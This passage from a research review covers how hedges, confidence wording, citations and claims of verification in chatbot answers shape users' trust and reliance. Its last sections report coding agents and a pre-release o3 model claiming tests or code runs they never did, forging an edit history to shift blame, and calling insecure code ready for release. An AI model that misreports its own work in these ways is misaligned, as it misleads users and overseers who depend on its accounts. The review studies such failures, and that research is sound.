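In the group without AI answers, agreement means that people reached the same conclusion as the AI on their own. First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges changed both in the same directions, but those changes could be due to chance. A direct comparison of the two kinds of hedge found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't establish that first-person hedges work better. Willingness to use the system again did differ, averaging 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones.

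Within each group, however, agreement fell more with the impersonal hedge. It lowered agreement with the answer it introduced from 84.7% to 70.9%, a statistically significant drop. The first-person hedge lowered agreement only from 79.5% to 73.4%, which could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues' exploratory figures suggest how both sets of results could be true.

| Answers shown | Participants' accuracy when the AI was right | Participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
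|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| All without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group: unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group: unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group: hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

People who had seen first-person hedges also resisted 43.6% of the system's unhedged errors, compared with 32.8% for people who had seen impersonal hedges and 33.0% for people who had seen none. "I'm not sure" may therefore make users more careful with the whole system, while "it's unclear" may make them more careful with only the answer it appears in. The participants' explanations fit this reading. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the hedges to limitations of the AI, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, which more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question.

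Random hedges raised people's accuracy in this experiment because the system was wrong half the time and people agreed with it too readily. With a more accurate system, random hedges could lower it. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If those effects held for other systems, random first-person hedges would help only while the system was right less than about 74% of the time (8.4 ÷ 11.4). For impersonal hedges, the same calculation gives about 57%. Both thresholds are based on rough estimates.

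Hedges removed only part of the overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a hedged answer still did worse than people who saw no AI answer.

Hedges had a much smaller effect in Kim and colleagues' study than in the trivia game, where reliance fell from 86% to 10%. Participants saw a full answer with an argument and links that took time to check. They could also check a hedged answer, find that it was right and agree with it, which is what a hedge should encourage. Participants reported basing fewer of their final answers on the AI when it hedged, and those in the first-person group searched the internet more often.

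### Model confidence, user belief and longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how closely readers' confidence in a model's answers matches the model's internal confidence. They used multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and short trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. They calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to its possible outputs. They chose questions from across the range of confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

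When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they rated the answers to the multiple-choice questions as much more accurate than they were. They were also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's estimates scored about 0.59 or 0.60, not far above chance, so most of the models' information about which answers were doubtful didn't reach the reader.

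In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. Each version came with a long explanation, a short one or none. People's estimates rose with each step in stated confidence, for all three models.

Longer explanations also increased belief. People rated answers with short explanations higher than answers with none, and answers with long explanations higher still. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score on this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. An answer that opens with "I'm not sure" can therefore regain some credibility if a long explanation follows.

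Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence p, using two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂:

- "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "sure" if p > θ₂

They did this by keeping only the ratings where the wording a participant saw happened to match the rule. In those ratings, participants' beliefs were closer to the models' true accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

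Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, however. They went along with the model 82% of the time, and when they chose a different option they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one. A hedge helps most when the user can check the answer. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants could search the web, and their accuracy rose as their agreement with the model fell.

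### Earlier answers, warmth and subject

The same words can also have different effects in different conversations. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used the trivia game in three experiments, each with 50 new players, to compare agents that differed in one respect at a time. Players again saw only the start of each answer.

The first experiment tested phrases of moderate confidence, such as "I'm pretty sure it's". One agent mixed them with certainty phrases, and the other mixed them with hedges. Players relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time with the confident agent and 57.4% with the hedging one. For "I'm pretty sure it's", the difference was 20 points. Moderate phrases sound more confident alongside "maybe" than alongside "I'm certain".

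Players rated the hedging agent less competent than the confident one (2.45 versus 3.35 out of 5), and fewer wanted to work with it again (39.8% versus 74%). A company that judged its chatbot by user ratings would have reason to prefer the confident agent, even though players in this experiment had no evidence that it was more accurate.

The second experiment tested the effect of warmth, using three agents with the same mix of phrases. They were called Agent37821, Gordon, and Marvin, and Marvin began half of its answers with "I'm happy to help!"

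| Kind of phrase | Agent37821 | Gordon | Marvin, all answers | Marvin, answers with the greeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty phrase | 86.4% | 88.0% | 89.2% | 91.0% |
| Moderate phrase | 47.4% | 49.3% | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| Hedge | 6.4% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 9.4% |

The greeting had the most effect on the moderate phrases, where players were least sure what to do. About half of Marvin's answers included it, so the figures imply that players relied on his other moderate answers about 48% of the time, much as they did with Gordon. The greeting seems to have raised reliance mainly on the answer it introduced, even though players rated Marvin as warmer overall. Zhou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.97 between perceived warmth and reliance, but they calculated it from averages for each warmth rating, which leave out most of the variation between people.

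In the third experiment, five agents answered questions on different subjects. Players relied on moderate phrases 58.5% of the time in college mathematics and 59.8% in abstract algebra, but only 49.6% in law. They relied on hedged answers 14.6% of the time in mathematics and 7.3% in law. The researchers suggest that people still think of computers as good at calculation. That may or may not be true of a particular language model, but a user who expects it will give the same hedge less weight in algebra than in law.

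### Reliance in other languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* repeated the trivia game with bilingual players, 45 for each of French, German and Japanese. Each player answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language, so the researchers could compare the same person's choices in both. They combined the results with the error rates of models' confidently worded answers to estimate an "overreliance risk":

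Risk = (share of certainty phrases that people rely on) × (share of answers with certainty phrases that are wrong)

| Language | People relied on certainty phrases | GPT-4o's answers with certainty phrases were wrong | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

French players were less likely than English players to rely on certainty phrases, but the model made enough errors in French that the risk was slightly higher than in English. In Japanese, both reliance and risk were higher than in English.

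The formula assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one, which is reasonable for obscure capitals but less reasonable for subjects they know. It also leaves out how often a model uses certainty phrases. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's epistemic markers were hedges, so a Japanese speaker would see confidently worded errors less often than the last column alone suggests.

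Those extra hedges protected players less than one might expect, because players also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Hedges are common in Japanese conversation, so a Japanese reader may take one as politeness or habit. The hedging agent in the earlier trivia game had a similar effect, since moderate phrases seemed stronger among hedges. Both results suggest that users might come to give each hedge less weight if developers trained a model to hedge far more often.

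Players relied on plain statements somewhat less in French and German than in English. The evidence that people read plain statements as certain therefore comes mainly from English speakers.

### Conversational style

A chatty manner can also make an answer seem more credible, even without any phrase about confidence. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, gives the example of a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

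People found the false information more credible when the style was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", their term for the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A chatty answer seems less like a machine's output, so readers are less suspicious of it. The experiment measured belief after one exchange, not reliance.

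The researchers also varied how participants could check the answer. Some saw only an icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a verification button to continue, some could choose whether to click one, and some had no such option. The icon alone made no difference. Credibility fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the choice did so. They may have been more sceptical to begin with, but that can't explain the drop among people who were required to click.

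A general warning also had little effect in an experiment by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, who showed 508 people a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, with or without a disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data. The disclaimer did not significantly change how credible people found the information or how trustworthy they found the chatbot, and their existing attitudes mattered more. Such a disclaimer applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help readers decide which answers to check first. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the AI hedged only some answers, and people relied on it less when it did.

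## Sourcing phrases and citations: whether they hold up and how users read them

Hedges and disclaimers give readers a reason to check an answer, and citations show them where to start. How much citations help depends on how often the sources exist and support the claims, and on how many readers check them.

### How a model comes to name a source

A model without access to documents predicts a reference word by word from its training, as it does any other text. It can therefore combine a believable title, a researcher who works in the field and a real journal into a citation for a paper that does not exist. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for AI-generated filings with fabricated citations.

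Chatbots with web access usually run a search and add the text they find to the model's prompt before the model writes an answer with links to those pages. The pages normally exist, since a search returned them, but the model can misread them or link to one that doesn't support its sentence. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, give the example of an answer stating that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of an exoplanet. The linked NASA page was about a different achievement, the telescope's first confirmation of an exoplanet.

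A system can also write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. For an experiment on trust, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) took answers from GPT-4, searched Google for pages relevant to each one and attached the top results as citations (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*). The pages had no influence on the answers, though they may still support them. But when an answer is wrong, a search for pages that resemble it can return pages that repeat the mistake or merely discuss the same subject.

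Readers usually can't tell whether a system used a cited source to write its answer or added the citation afterwards. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and one of them took a citation to imply that the information had come from that source. That inference is wrong if the system added the citation afterwards, even when the cited page supports the claim.

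Phrases such as "studies show" and "experts agree" name no source, so readers have none to find missing or irrelevant. A reader who doubts the claim has to search the literature, and failing to find such a study doesn't prove that none exists. The phrases can also accompany false claims as easily as true ones. In an experiment on how people judge chatbot answers, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026, *When Should I Trust This?*) put "Plant experts agree on the best care for a snake plant" both before correct advice to water the plant sparingly and before incorrect advice to water it every day. Biswas and Lin found that far more chatbot answers appealed to outside authority than included web addresses, so vague attribution may be much more common than citation.

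### Citation precision and recall

Liu and colleagues score citations in two ways:

Citation recall = (statements that their citations fully support) ÷ (all statements about the outside world)

Citation precision = (citations that support their statement) ÷ (all citations)

Recall is low if a model leaves many claims without adequate support, and precision is low if many of its citations don't support the claims they are attached to. A model that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall and very low precision.

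Suppose a chatbot answers a question about cycling with four sentences and five citations.

| Sentence | Citations | What the pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| "Cycling strengthens the heart and lowers cholesterol." | A and B | A covers only the heart, B only cholesterol |
| "It is easy on the knees." | C and D | C agrees; D is about bicycle prices |
| "It halves the risk of diabetes." | E | E reports a lower risk but gives no figure |
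| "It also improves sleep." | None | |

The citations fully support the first two sentences, so recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Pages A, B and C count towards precision, which is 3 out of 5, or 60%. A page that supports only part of a sentence counts if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single page does. A and B meet that condition, but E doesn't.

Both scores measure support and not truth, so a sentence that repeats a page's error still counts as supported.

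A chatbot can also raise its precision by citing sources more vaguely. If it replaced the link to page E with "research shows", precision would rise to 3 out of 4 and recall would stay at 2 out of 4, but the reader would lose the one page that could reveal the exaggeration. A developer who rewarded only precision in training might therefore get fewer bad citations but more appeals to unnamed research.

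### Audits from 2023 and 2025

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote answers with links: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Some of the unsupported sentences were harmless, because the researchers required a source even for statements as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic".

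Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations (a correlation of −0.96 between precision and perceived usefulness). Liu and colleagues suggest that some engines copied closely from web pages, which made their citations accurate but often left irrelevant material in the answer. The audit covered only four engines, so the pattern may not hold for others.

A much larger group of auditors examined news answers in 2025, in a study organised by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. It followed a smaller BBC study from February of that year. Journalists assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to DW, the German broadcaster and one of the 22 organisations that took part. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that they evaluated more than 3,000 answers. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show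 Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that the main results are based on 2,709 answers and that the journalists tested the free or consumer versions in 14 languages.

The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common type, with significant ones in 31% of answers. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other three assistants had them in fewer than 25%. If all four gave about the same number of answers, the other three averaged roughly 17%, so the overall 31% is a poor estimate of the rate for any one assistant.

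The companion toolkit by the EBU and BBC lists sourcing failures that include invented sources or links, false claims about whether a source is available, and sourcing claims that are inaccurate or impossible to verify. The last category covers vague attribution as well as false citation. Misattribution also harms the broadcaster, because readers may blame it for the assistant's error.

These percentages count answers, while Liu and colleagues' count citations, so the two aren't comparable. If each citation had an independent 10% chance of a serious fault, an answer with six citations would have a 47% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9⁶). The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since the EBU (2025) and its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism. They are looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling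 basis, which would show whether newer assistants cite more accurately.

### Whether cited answers are more often right

Citation precision and recall don't measure whether an answer with citations is more likely to be right than one without. The presence of citations is evidence that an answer is right only if citations are more common in right answers than in wrong ones. When a search engine puts links on nearly every answer, their presence gives users almost no information about which answers are right.

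AI models can also easily find real sources for wrong answers. Kim and colleagues took correct and incorrect answers to 12 difficult questions and asked Perplexity to explain why each one was correct. Its responses came with 5 to 10 sources. The researchers found that all of the sources were real and relevant, and that they tended to contain accurate information.

A fairer test would compare the same model with and without search. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Search Arena*, but they recorded which answer users preferred, not which was right. They turned off citations in the search version so that links couldn't sway the votes. Across 544 comparisons, users chose the search version 143 times and the other version 156 times, with 245 ties. On factual questions, however, they significantly preferred the search version.

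This suggests that searching improves factual answers, at least according to users. A genuine citation is therefore some reason to prefer an answer from a system that searches to one from a system that relies on memory. It is a much weaker reason to prefer one of two answers from the same search engine, since both will normally have links.

### Prestige as a reason to trust a source

Some sourcing phrases also present the source as reputable. For example, a chatbot might recommend a paper and add that it is highly cited or appeared at a leading conference. Readers can check these claims, but a highly cited paper may not be the one that best answers their question.

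In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested how much prestige affects which papers models recommend. They gave eight models 250 computer science queries, each with ten candidate papers, and asked for the best paper. The prompt included each paper's title, abstract, venue and citation count, and its authors' affiliations and h-indices (a measure of how often other researchers cite them). The team then swapped everything except the titles and abstracts between prominent and obscure papers.

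After the swap, 39.2% of the recommendations changed. Some would probably have changed anyway, because the same prompt can produce different answers at the models' default settings, which the test used. Only 40.9% of the changes favoured a paper with more apparent prestige. In another test, the researchers inflated the apparent prestige of middle-ranking papers. This changed 21.7% of recommendations, and 68.2% of those changes favoured higher prestige. Even so, the models chose the inflated papers only slightly more often than expected by chance (27.1% against 25.6%), so prestige had a real but modest effect on average.

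The swap changed 22.4% of GPT-5.4's recommendations and 63.2% of those from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In a pilot with three small models, the venue mattered most (a weight of 0.35 in the researchers' prestige score) and the citation count much less (0.14).

The models' stated reasons were a poor guide to this influence. With a neutral prompt, 31.6% of their justifications mentioned prestige. A strong instruction to ignore prestige cut that share to 7.6%, but the share of recommendations that changed with the swap fell only from 44.2% to 31.4%. If part of the 31.4% is ordinary variation between runs, the instruction reduced the influence of prestige by more than the figures show. Still, a justification that doesn't mention a paper's reputation is weak evidence that reputation played no part.

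### Trust in answers with real and random citations

Ding and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. The citations were either search results for that answer or random links from other participants' questions. They appeared as numerals, and participants saw a page's address only if they hovered over one.

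Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation raised trust nearly as much as five did, and the difference could be due to chance.

Participants checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. They probably read the sources even less often, because the researchers counted hovering over a citation number as a check, and hovering showed only the source's address. Participants had less trust in the answers they checked than in the others, but they may have checked those answers because they already doubted them, so this doesn't show that checking reduced their trust. Their trust in later answers didn't fall significantly, even after they checked a random citation.

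In the abstract, Ding and colleagues write that the increase in trust held even when the citations were random. Their regression supports a weaker conclusion. Without the terms for age, education and other personal characteristics, it is:

Trust = constant + 0.394 (if the answer has citations) − 0.268 (if the citations are random)

Compared with no citations, valid citations therefore raised trust by 0.394 points and random ones by 0.126 (0.394 − 0.268). The paper contains no significance test of the 0.126-point increase. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives it a standard error of about 0.1, so it could easily be due to chance. The one direct test compared uncited answers (average 7.73) with answers whose random citations people had checked (average 7.55), and the difference was not significant.

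The 0.268-point penalty for random citations is also puzzling, because random and valid citations looked identical until someone moved the mouse over them. Answers whose random citations had been checked scored about 0.7 points below the implied average for answers with valid citations. Even if all 193 checks had been of random citations, they would account for only about 0.16 points of the penalty. Much of the rest may come from chance differences between the groups, since each person saw only one kind of citation. The regression also treats one person's ten ratings as coming from ten different people, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are. The experiment is good evidence that valid citations raise trust, but it doesn't settle whether random ones do.

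### Votes by users and by researchers

Search Arena, which collected votes in spring 2025, has far more data on how ordinary users respond to citations. Users typed a query, read answers from two unnamed models with web search, and voted for the better one. Miroyan and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how much each feature of an answer changes its odds of winning. Longer answers and answers that cited more sources won more often.

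For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used a language model to label each cited page as supporting the claim it was cited for, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Answers with more supporting citations were more likely to win, and so were answers with more irrelevant ones, by nearly the same amount (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, an increase of one step on the standardised scale in either kind of citation raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

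Users may not have opened the links, but some of the irrelevant citations would have been hard to spot anyway because the claim differed only subtly from what the page contained. Others led to pages that were only loosely related to the claim. Longer answers have room for more citations, both relevant and irrelevant, so part of the association between citations and user preference may reflect a taste for detail. Answers that cited Wikipedia won slightly less often, so users did not simply prefer well-known references. Wikipedia's articles may have been too broad or too out of date for the question.

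Researchers who judged scientific answers seem at first to have wanted the opposite. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed votes from two collections, SciArena and ResearchQA, whose judges had access to the cited papers. They measured the diversity of an answer's citations by their entropy:

Diversity = −(sum over all sources of p × log₂ p)

Here p is the share of the answer's citations that go to a given source. An answer that cites eight papers once each has a diversity of 3. If it cites one paper five times and three others once each, it still has eight citations, but its diversity falls to about 1.55.

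The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when its lead over its rival on each measure grew by one standard deviation.

| | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 102 researchers | 31 PhD-level annotators |
| Comparisons | 12,249 | 169 |
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatches between text and reference list | Not measured | −10.1 |

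These preferences conflict less with those of Search Arena's users than they seem to. Miroyan and colleagues counted cited sources, whereas Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of extra citations with diversity held constant. At constant diversity, an answer gains citations mainly by citing the same papers again, so the researchers probably disliked the repetition. They favoured answers with higher diversity scores, which spread their citations over more papers, much as ordinary users favoured answers with more sources.

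The researchers' access to the papers may also explain less than it appears to. Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether the papers supported the claims, so their results don't show that the researchers would have penalised Search Arena's irrelevant citations. The mismatches that counted against an answer were in-text citations missing from the reference list and listed references that the text never cited. A careful reader could find these without opening a paper, although the AI judges in the same study showed no comparable aversion to them. Both analyses are correlational, and the researchers also differed from Search Arena's users in expertise and in the questions they judged.

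### When sources reduce reliance on errors

Kim and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that measured reliance as well as opinions. They gave 308 people in the United States hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, along with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither.

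| Theta's answer came with | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as a useful reliability phrase should. They cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation and by about 6 when there was one. Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the smaller figure is probably closer to everyday use.

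Most people never opened a source. Of the 308 participants, 189 clicked on none, and participants opened at least one source in about 26% of the cases where sources were available. Their accuracy on the questions that Theta got wrong was:

- 19.5% when the answer had no sources
- 24.2% when it had sources but they opened none
- 37.0% when they opened at least one

Sources raised accuracy on these questions by about 8 points. More than half of that gain came from the quarter of cases in which people opened a source, which contributed 0.25 × (37.0 − 19.5), or 4.4 points. The other three quarters contributed 0.75 × (24.2 − 19.5), or 3.5 points. The people who opened a source may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources themselves may have contributed less than these figures suggest. When participants opened a source, they still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time.

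Sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. Without explanations, average confidence in the final answer was 5.43 out of 7 with sources and 4.92 without. Participants rated Theta's wrong answers as better justified when those answers had sources (3.90 against 2.81). Judging by the ratings alone, sources made wrong answers more convincing, but they reduced agreement with those answers.

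This explains much of the difference from the less favourable studies. Ding and colleagues recorded trust, and Search Arena recorded preferences, so neither measured whether people acted on a wrong answer. The quality of the sources also differed. Theta's sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate even when its answer was wrong, so opening one could reveal the error. Opening a random link could show only that the citation was worthless, and an irrelevant page might contain nothing about the claim. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or broken sources could increase overreliance by making an answer look more trustworthy.

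Blanchard and colleagues similarly argue in their review that sources make answers easier to check, while explanations can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. They also describe an experiment in which a measure focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific misinformation. Only six of the 18 studies in their comparison examined whether people verified anything, so accounts of how citations change people's decisions still rely largely on inference.

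### Source labels and "experts agree"

Warren and colleagues tested "factuality indicators", labels or wording meant to help readers judge an answer, in an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer, either right or wrong, about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence rating (as a label, a speech bubble or a percentage), source icons, source icons plus a phrase such as "Plant experts agree", or no indicator.

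The type of indicator made little difference. Answers with source icons alone scored 3.79 out of 5 for perceived accuracy, not significantly higher than any other version. Answers with both icons and wording scored highest on whether they gave readers enough information to judge their accuracy, even though readers saw only screenshots and could not open the sources. These answers averaged 3.50, compared with 3.34 for the confidence bubble.

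The level of confidence mattered more. Perceived accuracy averaged 3.77 for answers with high-confidence indicators and 3.62 for those with low-confidence ones. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the indicators' confidence level affected people's judgments as much as correctness did, although both effects were small. The analysis combined ratings, percentages and phrases about experts or sources, so it doesn't isolate the effect of vague attribution. But the effect of high confidence didn't differ significantly between these formats, so "Plant experts agree" may have worked about as well as a percentage.

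The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, the type of indicator had no significant effect on trust, while correctness had a very large effect. On average, trust fell more among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator than among those who had seen a low-confidence one. In everyday use, people are seldom told whether an answer is right, so their first impression, which the indicator affects slightly, may be the only one they form.

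Warren and colleagues separately surveyed 1,000 AI users in the United States, and only 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers. Reviewing the chatbot's sources was one of the most common ways of checking. This is compatible with the low checking rates in the experiments, because someone who opens one link in ten can truthfully say they sometimes check.

A link alone may convince some readers that an answer was researched. One of eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". That impression would have been false in Ding and colleagues' experiment, because the search began only after GPT-4 had written the answer.

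## Claims to have checked, tested or verified the answer

Phrases such as "I looked this up", "I ran the tests" and "I double-checked the total" are explicit claims that the model did something, whereas a link only implies that it did some research. Most of the evidence on such claims comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands for a programmer, because these systems keep a log of their actions.

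### How a false checking claim arises

To run a test, the model writes a tool call. A separate program executes it and adds the output to the text the model reads next. When the model later writes its report, the test output is usually still in its context, which makes an accurate report more likely. But nothing in this process checks the report against the log of tool calls and outputs, or blocks a sentence that the log contradicts.

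A standard form for reporting checks doesn't prevent false claims. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents ended a task by filling in a short form with a yes-or-no field for whether the tests had passed. The agents filled in that field themselves, so a "yes" could still be wrong.

A claim to have checked an answer is unjustified if the model made no check, if the check failed, or if the check was too weak to support the conclusion. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in code that reads dates. The project has 42 tests, small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one.

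| Step | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| 1 | Agent runs all 42 tests: 40 pass, 2 fail |
| 2 | Agent edits the code |
| 3 | Agent runs the 2 failed tests again: both pass |
| 4 | Agent edits the code again |
| 5 | Agent reports: "Fixed. All tests pass." |

"All tests pass" is justified only if the agent ran all 42 tests on the final version of the code and none failed. The log shows that the agent ran all 42 once, and two failed. It edited the code, reran those two tests, and then edited the code again without running any more. The claim is therefore unjustified, even though the agent did some testing and the final code may be correct. An accurate report would be "The two failing tests passed after my first edit. I haven't run any tests since my second."

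If the log contained no test runs, the agent would have made no check. If the tests had failed at step 3, it would have reported a failed check as a success. Even if all 42 tests had passed on the final code, the agent could have claimed only that "all tests pass". To claim that the bug was "fixed", it would have needed a test that triggers the original bug.

### Real checks that prove too little

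Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe several checks of this kind. One agent ran a program that looks for errors in code, kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." That line doesn't show whether the program found errors, and a later check found a formatting error. Another agent ran a 19-millisecond test of a plugin, using a stand-in for the real software, and assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

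These examples come from 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 21 of them (6.2%), the agent misreported the result of a check. In 56 (16.5%), it treated a real edit, operation or partial check as proof that something worked. Users may notice some errors more easily than others, so these percentages may not reflect how often agents make each kind of error.

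Agents do often run tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents, two of which, Claude Code and Codex CLI, had readable tool calls. It reports that these two ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps. Across its experiments, the study also confirmed 13 messages that claimed more than the work had achieved. Two of these messages reported completion when the work passed none of the tests hidden from the agents.

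### Code that o3 could not run

*Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, published by the research lab Transluce in April 2025, documents early cases in which a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 claimed checks it hadn't done. The model had no tool for running code in Transluce's tests, yet it repeatedly claimed to have run some. In one conversation, it wrote that it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, it gave a user a large "prime" number and claimed to have tested it with a program. The number wasn't prime, and when the user objected, the model attributed the mistake to a copying error.

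Transluce could tell that these claims were false without a log, because a model without a code tool cannot run code. An ordinary user may not know which tools a chatbot has, and the same claim would be plausible from a version that could run code. Transluce was looking for such conversations, so its examples show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

### Complaints about coding agents

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, looked for failures that users had reported. They collected 16,586 issues (public bug reports and complaints) from the GitHub pages of 13 AI models and coding tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. Three of the failure categories concern false reports by the AI.

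| Category | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim of action | 86 | An agent said repeatedly that it had reversed an unauthorised change, but it hadn't |
| Forged evidence | 53 | An agent invented a history of edits to shift the blame for a crash |
| False assurance | 50 | An agent called code ready for release when it had 16 serious security holes |

One incident can belong to several categories, so the total number of incidents may be lower than 189. Al Hasan and Biswas call the first category "deception", but they use the word to describe what the agent wrote, not any intent. The counts also depend on how the researchers classified the data. When they separately classified what agents had done during each kind of task, they counted deception 133 times in bug fixing and explanation alone.

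The 86 incidents are 16% of the confirmed failures, but that isn't the rate at which agents make false claims. Calculating that rate would require the total number of claims the agents made. The same 86 complaints could have come from a thousand claims or ten million. People don't complain when a claim such as "I reversed the change" is true, or when it is false but they believe it. Severe failures are also more likely to be reported, since few people would publicly report a miscounted file.

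Records of whole conversations include less dramatic errors. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. The agent had reported inaccurately on its own work in 22.6% of these episodes. Because this percentage covers only episodes in which the developer responded this way, it excludes every false report that the developer believed or silently worked around.

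The share of episodes involving false reports rose between February 2025 and April 2026, even as the number of episodes per user message fell. The rise may partly reflect a shift towards command-line sessions, where false reports made up more of the episodes than in code editors (26.7% against 20.4%). When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the rise wasn't statistically significant in either, so it doesn't clearly show that agents' reports became less honest.

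### Measured rates of false reports

Researchers can calculate the rate of false reports when they choose the reports before knowing which are false. Yang and colleagues did this with 435 reports from randomly sampled sessions, comparing each with the log of the work before it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used two sets of simulated tasks in which a program checks the outcome. In tau2-bench, agents act as customer-service staff, and in AppWorld they use everyday apps such as email and payments. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build or modify other agents, then compared what the delivered agents claimed with what they had done.

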